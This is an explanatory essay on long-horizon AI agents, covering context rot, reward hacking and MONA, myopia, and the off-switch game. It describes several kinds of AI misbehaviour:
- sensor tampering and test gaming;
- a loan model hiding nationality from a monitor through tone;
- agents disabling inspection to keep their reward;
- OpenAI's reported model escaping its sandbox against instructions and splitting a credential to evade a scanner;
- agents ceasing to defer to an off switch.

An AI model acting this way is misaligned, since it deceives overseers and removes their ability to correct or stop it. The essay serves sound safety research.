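*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an early example of extra information making a trained agent worse. *Imitation learning* trains an agent to predict what an expert did in recorded situations. In the example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An agent that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the recordings well, but on the road the agent doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after it brakes. If a cover hides the dashboard, the agent has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian,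 so it drives better.

Suppose a recording has 200 frames and the expert brakes during 20 frames in a row. The rule "do what the light shows you did last" is wrong on only two frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it matches the expert 99% of the time. A rule based on whether pedestrians are present might match 97% of the time. Training that rewards only agreement with the recording favours the first rule, which never brakes if the light is off at the start.

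In the recordings, the light was good evidence of what the expert thought of the road, but once the imitator is driving, it reflects only the imitator's own last action. More recordings of the same kind won't correct the mistake, because the light predicts the expert's actions equally well in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in control tasks and Atari games by adding the agent's previous action to its input. In the games, they drew a symbol for that action on the screen. Imitators given the previous action tended to score worse. They proposed training one policy that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then finding the right subset to hide by asking the expert a few questions or by trying the policy out.

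### Padding that contains no information

Text that has nothing to do with the task can also affect language models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting up to 30,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of unrelated essays between the facts and the question that followed. In the simplest task, the facts were the values of 50 variables, and the model had to add three of them.

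Du and colleagues separately asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check whether they could still find them. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral 7B recited the variable-sum problems perfectly 99% of the time, but its accuracy at solving them fell from 68% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B recited multiple-choice problems as reliably as before, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63% to 39%.

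They then made the padding less distracting by replacing the essays with blank space. In another test, they blocked the model from reading the padding at all, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. They also put the blank space before the facts, which left the facts next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 tokens of padding.

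| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Blank space | Unreadable padding | Blank space before the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums of variables | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Mistral, sums of variables | 68% | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 71% | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
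| Mistral, multiple choice | 54% | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

Distraction therefore explains only part of the loss. A model that can't read the padding still receives each token's position, and Du and colleagues link the remaining loss to position biases that models learn in training.

Du and colleagues summarise the losses too broadly, as 13.9% to 85% across five models with perfect retrieval. The range describes percentage-point losses in the two small open models with essay padding, though Llama lost less than 13.9 points on school mathematics. Retrieval wasn't always perfect either, since Llama's recitation score fell by 17 points in the task where its accuracy fell by 85. The recitation test also shows only that a model can copy the facts when told to, not that it looks them up while solving the problem.

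Du and colleagues tested the other three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model, only with blank space and without a recitation check. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points at the longest length, and Gemini gained 6 on school mathematics. Claude fell from 82% to 15% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so Claude may have failed to answer in the required form. Its reported results on two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

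The remedy was to have the model recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only those facts and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% with no padding, so some of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents.

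A model can first extract the relevant facts from its context and then work only from those. An ideal agent would never prefer this shorter context to the full one, but it helps a model that handles short contexts better than long ones, provided the model extracts the right facts. If the model leaves out a fact it needs, it can't recover that fact in the second step.

### Searches that end too early

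An agent's context usually grows through its own work, much of which may have failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of research on agent failures (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), describes a test in which web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short tasks. When the same tasks came inside a longer history, success fell below 10%, although the relevant information was still in the context. The agents mostly lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops.

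Researchers call this kind of decline *context rot*. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, using agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. They tested four large open models on three benchmarks, allowing each agent up to 100 turns. Another language model sorted the runs by how they ended, and its labels matched human labels in 98.7% of 300 runs.

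The agents often stopped well before they ran out of turns or context. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 gave up in 39% of runs and in another 20% gave a wrong answer that it marked as uncertain. Only 8% of its runs ended in a confident wrong answer, and none ended because of either limit.

These agents stopped early even though they would have lost nothing by using their remaining turns. If searching had carried a penalty, stopping could have made sense, because repeated failure is evidence that a question is hard. But the agents also stopped early on questions they could answer. When an agent failed a question that it got right in at least 80% of its attempts, it had often given up or offered an answer it doubted.

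Xia and colleagues suggest that the record of failure itself makes agents stop. They measured the share of steps in each run where the agent's reasoning showed repeated failure or no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more such steps more often ended in giving up or in a doubtful wrong answer. Longer runs also ended in these ways more often than shorter runs with a similar share of such steps. These comparisons can't show cause by themselves, since hard questions produce longer runs, more failures and more giving up.

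Stronger evidence comes from changing what the agent sees. Xia and colleagues told agents to keep searching after they had stopped, up to twice per run, but this made almost no difference. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the share of runs in which the agent gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context had a much larger effect, as these BrowseComp results show.

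| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5: correct | Qwen3.5: gave up or doubtful wrong answer | Qwen3.5: no answer before a limit | Qwen3.5: tool calls per run | GLM-4.7: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 | 33.8% |
| A summary once the context reaches 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 | 49.0% |
| Only the latest result once it reaches 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 41 | 46.0% |
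| The results of the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 41 | 42.0% |
| The last three turns' results, with summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 47 | 44.6% |
| Short reports from sub-agents that do the searching | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 | 44.0% |

Every method raised accuracy, but each also made the agent search for longer, so the gains don't show that the agent searches better with a shorter context. With summaries, Qwen3.5 almost never gave up, but it made more than twice as many tool calls and often reached a limit without answering. Apparently, many of the runs in which it gave up without summaries would have failed even if it had kept searching.

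Xia and colleagues therefore treat context management as a way to use more computation on a question. They compared it with running the ordinary agent several times, discarding the runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and taking a majority vote among the rest. When both used the same number of tool calls, the best context-management method did better on the two benchmarks where agents gave up most. On the third, repeated runs matched or beat it.

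It is less clear how much context to cut. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, it gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer in 20.2% of runs, up from 2.4%. But its accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 45.0%, well within the variation between runs. Xia and colleagues recommend sub-agents for models that are better at agentic tasks. They base this on three models: sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 and did well with GLM-5.0, but were among the worst for GLM-4.7. Without context management, however, Qwen3.5 was only 2.6 points ahead of GLM-4.7 on average.

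### Deleting the agent's own record

Shortening the context had the opposite effect in Mittal's (2026) *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine models on synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In one task, the agent repeatedly updates several account balances and then reports one of them. In the others, it tracks a variable through repeated reassignments or repeatedly edits a short string.

Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. In the ordinary version, the agent received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed version, it also received one per turn but saw only recent history and a state carried forward from earlier turns. In the third version, it received all the operations in a single message. Mittal calls this version "padded", although it contains no irrelevant text.

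The agents did best with the full history at every length. Mittal compared the rates of decline using the *logit slope*, which here is the change in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubles. It was −0.44 with the full history, −0.69 with the compressed one and −0.40 with everything in one message. The difference between the full-history and compressed slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the full-history and single-message slopes are statistically indistinguishable. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time at 2 steps, these slopes imply that at 32 steps it would succeed 41% of the time with the full history and 20% with the compressed one.

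This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because padding adds text but leaves every fact in place, while deletion can remove facts that the agent still needs. Suppose an account starts at 100, gains 30 and loses 50, but the agent records the balance as 90 instead of 80. The agent can recalculate if the three entries are still in its context, but if only the recorded balance is left, every later balance will be wrong by 10.

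Either change can hurt a language model's performance, so shortening its context helps only if the deleted text did more harm than good. Old search results are often pages that didn't contain the answer, and a summary can preserve the few useful findings. But every entry in a ledger matters, and the agents in *T1* that repeated finished work after their summaries failed had also lost a record they needed.

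The experiment doesn't establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline. In the full-history version, more steps also meant more text, and compressing the history removed information as well as text. Separating the two causes would require adding irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same, as Du and colleagues did, or replacing the history with a state that is guaranteed to be correct. Thirty-two short operations are also probably too little text to show the effects Du and colleagues measured at thousands of tokens. The result supports Mittal's practical warning that cutting an agent's history to save money can make it less reliable.

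### Does every agent eventually collapse?

Mittal also argues that agents are certain to fail on long enough tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it completes H steps with probability r^H. For any r below 1, this approaches zero as H grows.

The worst decline came in a fourth task, where the agent follows a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. These are the success rates for five of the nine models.

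| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A test with only two or four links would have missed the problem in three of these models. But the results don't fit the formula well. GPT-4o mini's success rate drops sharply after four links, and Qwen2.5 7B did better with 16 links than with 4. Every rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length. With so few attempts, a measured rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 38%.

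The formula fitted better than two alternative curves in 28 of the study's 36 combinations of model and task. However, accuracy per step in the longer runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so r wasn't constant.

Mittal's projections also don't follow from the formula. The average reliability per step was 0.61, which gives a success rate of about 2% at 8 steps and practically zero at 100, but Mittal reports 42% and 24%. No single reliability produces both figures, since 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986. Averaging separate projections for many models and tasks could give numbers like these, because a few very reliable cases would keep the average high, but that average would not follow the formula.

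Mittal's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its models were old when it appeared in September 2026. Even if decline is certain, how soon it comes matters a great deal. An agent with a reliability of 0.61 per step is more likely than not to fail within two steps. At 0.99, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it also finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its reliability is effectively 0.999, and it has about an even chance of completing 693 steps. A programming agent can often repair its mistakes because it can run its code and see what fails, but an agent that has misapplied an edit to a string gets no such warning.

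METR's measurements suggest that decline comes much later for newer models on software tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in 2025, METR's researchers found that leading models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours of skilled human work. If a 16-hour task took 500 dependent steps, a 50% chance of success would imply that each step succeeded about 99.86% of the time, counting corrected errors as successes.

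These figures are consistent with the claim that success declines with task length, which METR's method assumes. They measure a model's overall ability on software tasks, so they don't show whether a longer context helped or hurt the model.

The longest estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

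When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

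Results on real work may be less impressive. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often depend on other people and have goals that change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in practice. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. If failures came at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80% horizon of only about five hours.

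## Does a longer planning horizon make an AI agent more dangerous?

Most of the failures so far lowered the reward an agent collected. But the reward is only a proxy for what the agent's designers want, so a longer horizon can raise the reward while making the outcome worse for them.

Suppose a sensor determines an agent's reward. Each step of honest work earns the agent 1 point and is worth 1 point to the designers. If the agent tampers with the sensor instead, it earns nothing on the first step and 2 points on every later step, but none of this is worth anything to the designers.

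| Steps the agent plans ahead | Reward for honest work | Reward for tampering | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | works honestly |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | tampers |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | tampers |

If the task has no end and the agent discounts by γ, honest work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and tampering 2γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is worth more once γ exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to an effective horizon of two steps.

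An agent that plans ten steps ahead here correctly predicts that it will collect 18 points, unlike an agent that overfits its model. More data would only make it more certain that tampering increases its score.

The short-sighted agent works honestly only because tampering loses it a point on the first step. If tampering earned 2 points on that step, an agent that planned one step ahead would tamper too.

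### Training without future reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that have no incentive to make such investments. They define *reward hacking* as behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as tampering with the sensor and then collecting the extra points.

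Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns now and with the later reward it makes possible. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits action a in state s only with

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the sensor example, an honest step earns 1 plus its approval, and the first step of tampering earns 0 plus its approval. Training therefore favours tampering only if the overseer rates it more than 1 point above honest work. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the tampering, as long as they see no special reason to approve of it.

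In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two ways an agent can acquire foresight. Training can find whatever plans lead to high reward, or the reward can already include someone's judgement about the future. The MONA method allows only the second, so the agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. The safest overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might correctly bet that the agent will score highly without revealing that it will do so by cheating. If the overseer bases approval on the actual result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement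 learning.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one simple grid game. In each task, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was repeating one easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This program scored slightly better than a correct one because long programs incurred a penalty. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted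 the list. Across the problems, it scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on the tests the models wrote themselves, but higher on tests that the researchers had kept back.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised references to nationality in the summary.

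The model trained in the ordinary way got a near-perfect score with almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

The monitor had little effect on this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to pass itself hidden information, but not that penalties taught it to hide the information.

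The researchers also tried basing the approval on a loan decision by a fixed copy of the model. The hack returned because a summary that leaked nationality again received a higher reward on the first step.

In the third task, *Camera Dropbox*, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a 4×4 grid. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent that planned one step ahead delivered a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera.

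In a variant where it took more boxes to block the camera, the agent started hacking only at a longer planning horizon. Designers can't easily use this to choose a safe horizon, because they don't know in advance how many steps the shortest hack will take.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

The MONA models earned less measured reward than the others in both language tasks. This is almost unavoidable, because only ordinary training optimises the total reward. MONA did better by the designers' standards because the measured reward was wrong. With a correct reward, MONA could at best match ordinary training, assuming both found the best policy for their own objectives.

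How much worse the agent does depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward when an expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and is therefore perfect if the expert is. But an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy that looks pointless to its overseer. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake.

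Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, disputed that example when he interviewed Lindner. In his account, Lee and the commentators were surprised by the move but took it seriously, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it would surpass the amateur. That would measure how much playing strength MONA gives up in a game where the reward is correct. Lindner expected a myopically trained system to surpass its overseers in some fields, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written.

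MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty then discouraged this. A chatbot can likewise earn a high rating by flattering its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, as long as designers keep the steps small. A very capable agent might do serious damage in one step, so its steps might have to be very short.

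"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" (2025) advised against using MONA for existing systems, where developers could usually notice and correct reward hacking. It proposed the method for future systems whose hacks people might not recognise.

### How strong is the evidence for MONA?

Filan also questioned the programming result, because if the first step rewarded only correctness, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones and MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner agreed that the scoring model's preference for thorough tests was probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't write easy ones. He considered this realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange.

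The comparison still shows that later reward caused the hacking, since both agents had the same scorer. But MONA only removes the pressure to hack. If the overseer is indifferent, the agent's behavior depends on its existing habits.

Filan raised another objection, from the researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer can be fooled by the future they imagine. Suppose an AI is writing a novel that will contain propaganda in favour of AI. After the first paragraph, the overseer correctly foresees that the book will sell well but misses the propaganda, and so approves, which rewards the first step of a multi-step hack. An overseer who foresaw both the sales and the propaganda, or neither, would do no harm. Lindner thought it unlikely that a person would predict the result well but misunderstand how it came about, though he accepted that a prediction market could fail in this way.

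The one follow-up experiment, in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), adds little. It replaced the ideal approval with simple statistical models trained to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

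Heath took the first two rows from data that the MONA researchers had released, so they are not an independent replication. The third row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task, one that hacks, or neither.

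### The argument against long-term planning agents

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues consider agents that choose plans by how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind, trained by reinforcement learning, would have an incentive to take control of its reward and prevent people from interfering. Tests might not reveal this, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that regulators ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

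Extending the sensor example shows why the horizon matters to this argument. Suppose the agent can tamper only at the start, and an inspector discovers the tampering after it has produced four rewards and then stops all further reward. The agent can also take three extra steps, without reward, to disable the inspection.

| Steps planned ahead | Honest work | Tamper | Disable the inspection and tamper |
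|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 32 |

An agent that plans five steps ahead tampers and gets caught. One that plans 20 steps ahead has more future reward to protect, so it disables the inspection before tampering. If it can't disable the inspection, it works honestly. A longer horizon therefore makes oversight a stronger deterrent when the agent can't defeat it, but gives the agent more reason to defeat it when it can.

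The easiest assumption to dispute in this argument is that a capable agent will choose its actions by their long-run reward. Training on tasks that last a day doesn't directly reward a plan that takes a year, and an agent can learn useful habits without learning to pursue reward itself. MONA also suggests that the length of an agent's plans may be the wrong thing to restrict. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah agree that rewarding long-run outcomes strengthens the incentive to seek power or resources, but they designed the method to allow long plans that an overseer understands. These objections don't show that long-horizon training is safe, and a developer who can measure success reliably has a commercial reason to use it.

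### Why short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent

A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph, because it imitates people who planned what they wrote. Training it further on immediate reward doesn't remove that ability. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent might have long-term goals from another source and take a single step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward the agent for taking such a step, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't take one.

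*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking. In its example, an agent can press a button that earns 1 point in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent presses it, so an agent that refrains is giving up reward now to get more later, just as a deceptive agent might behave well during training so that it can pursue other aims after its release.

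Selection over several episodes can favour agents that refrain from pressing, even if each training update uses only one episode. Suppose developers run many agents and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. Agents that refrain average 0 points per episode, while agents that press average 1 − 10 = −9 after the first episode. The agents that refrain replace those that press, so developers can introduce a long horizon through their choice of which agents to keep, even if nobody meant to reward concern for the next episode. Krueger and colleagues studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a test based on the prisoner's dilemma.

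An agent that cares only about the present episode may also refrain from pressing if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned as it does. Its own pressing would then be evidence that the predecessor pressed too, which would leave it with −9 instead of 0. Evidential decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason.

Uncertainty about which step it has reached can have a similar effect on an agent. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. The agent refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for an immediate benefit.

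A short-sighted agent can also have the wrong goal. If its goal at each moment is to leave the button alone, it never presses it, however little it cares about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the most worrying version, a short-term goal of doing well in training, as unlikely to arise in practice.

One proposed remedy is to build agents that can't reason in these ways. An agent that uses ordinary causal decision theory ignores what its choice reveals about other copies of itself, but *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that it would have a reason to change itself into an agent that takes this into account.

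A stricter proposal from 2021, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, has the agent assume that its action can't influence the decisions of any other agent, including its own later self. In the loan task, an LCDT agent would have no reason to hide nationality in the summary, because it assumes the summary can't affect the later decision. It would also have no reason to write a useful summary, unless writing one earned an immediate reward. Designers would also have to specify which parts of the world count as agents. LCDT describes how an agent should reason but not how to train a neural network to reason that way.

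### Harm beyond the horizon

A short horizon can itself be dangerous. Suppose a robot saves 1 point by not oiling a machine, which then breaks down ten steps later at a loss of 50. A robot that plans ten steps ahead, counting the present one, doesn't oil the machine, because the breakdown comes on the eleventh. Once the breakdown comes within its horizon, the robot can correct the mistake if it can repair the damage at a small loss, but not if the damage is permanent.

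An agent that discounts by γ and has no fixed cut-off oils the machine if 50γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.68. But in the original sensor example, an agent tampers at any γ above 0.5, so no single discount factor avoids both the tampering and the breakdown.

MONA can handle both cases if the overseer knows about the breakdown and gives oiling more than 1 point of approval. It then depends on the overseer to foresee every serious delayed harm. A far-sighted agent with an accurate model might foresee a breakdown that its overseer missed, and would avoid it if the breakdown lowered its reward. If the reward left out the harm, neither kind of agent would have a reason to prevent it.

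The button example has the same problem in reverse. The goal there is an agent that reliably takes 1 point now and loses 10 later, because that agent wouldn't sacrifice present reward to deceive anyone. Outside the example, the same disposition would lead an agent to damage something valuable for a small immediate gain.

### Long tasks and long plans

An agent can also cause harm over a long task without planning far ahead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results on a training benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the *sandbox*, the restricted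 environment meant to block outside access, and then made the public submission.

Escaping a sandbox takes persistence but not necessarily a long plan. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. Neither agent needs to plan beyond its current attempt. Longer runs also caused trouble because OpenAI's models became worse at retaining their instructions, which is a problem with context. Training them to retain the instructions helped them keep following those instructions for longer.

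In a second incident, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an access credential and blocked it. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Splitting the credential was useful only because the model could reassemble it later, so this had the structure of a multi-step hack, but a planner needs to look only a few steps ahead to find it. OpenAI doesn't report how far ahead the model planned or whether its training had rewarded such behaviour.

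OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately wasn't enough, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. This is compatible with MONA, which relies on judging single steps. MONA's overseer influences what an agent learns, and under MONA a harmless-looking first step gets no extra credit when the second step succeeds. OpenAI's scanner was meant to stop a model that was already pursuing a forbidden result, and at that point a reviewer has to look at the whole sequence to see what the model is doing.

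OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It didn't publish how often the incidents had happened before or how many the monitor missed.

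## Does a better-informed AI agent defer more to people?

OpenAI's monitor can end a bad run only if the agent doesn't get around it, and a long planning horizon can give an agent a reason to try. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent tries to serve a user but is unsure what she wants, and it treats her decision to stop it as evidence about her preferences.

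### A stop as evidence

The agent is considering an action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for the user to either allow the action or switch the agent off. The agent's payoff is the action's value to the user, which only she knows, or 0 if the agent is switched off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 2 on average. A user who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The extra 4 points are the value of the information in her decision.

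Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless user never lowers the expected payoff. If U is the action's value, the advantage of waiting over the agent's best alternative is

min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

The first quantity, here 6, is the gain the agent would miss by switching itself off. The second, here 4, is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. The advantage is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is.

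Waiting helps only because the user's decision depends on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield 1 instead of 2, and the agent would do better by acting.

### How learning more ends the deference

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting yields 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than acting. Waiting loses this advantage as the agent becomes surer that the action is good.

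| Agent's confidence | Acting yields | Waiting yields | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | waits |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | either |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | acts without asking |

If the agent's confidence is p and the user's error rate is e, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p − e). Waiting is better when 1 − p > e, that is, when the agent is more likely than the user to be wrong about the action.

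Between the first row and the third, the agent's expected payoff rose from 5 to 9, but it was no longer willing to let the user stop it. Part of that rise is luck, since the evidence could also have lowered the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent is 60% sure and can run a free test that will leave it either 95% or 5% sure. Its confidence after the test has to average 60%, so it has a 61% chance of ending up at 95%. It acts without asking if it is 95% sure and switches itself off if it is 5% sure, for an average payoff of 5.5. The test raises the expected payoff by half a point, and the agent doesn't defer to the user after either result.

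If the agent's confidence is justified, the user is better off when it acts without asking. But suppose the agent is 95% sure and the true probability is still 60%. Acting then yields 2 instead of the expected 9, while asking would have yielded 5. The agent calculates that asking would lose half a point, when it would actually gain 3. The agent has bypassed the switch, so the user can't use it to correct the mistake.

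Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. In their simulations, though, making the agent less sure than its evidence warranted also made it less useful. It became more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer.

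A fixed error rate is also too simple, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a user who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 12% of the time and one worth −1 about 45% of the time. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

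σ²D − |μ|C,

where D measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and C is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, and a strong opinion counts against it. Sometimes the agent should not wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

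### Listening and obeying

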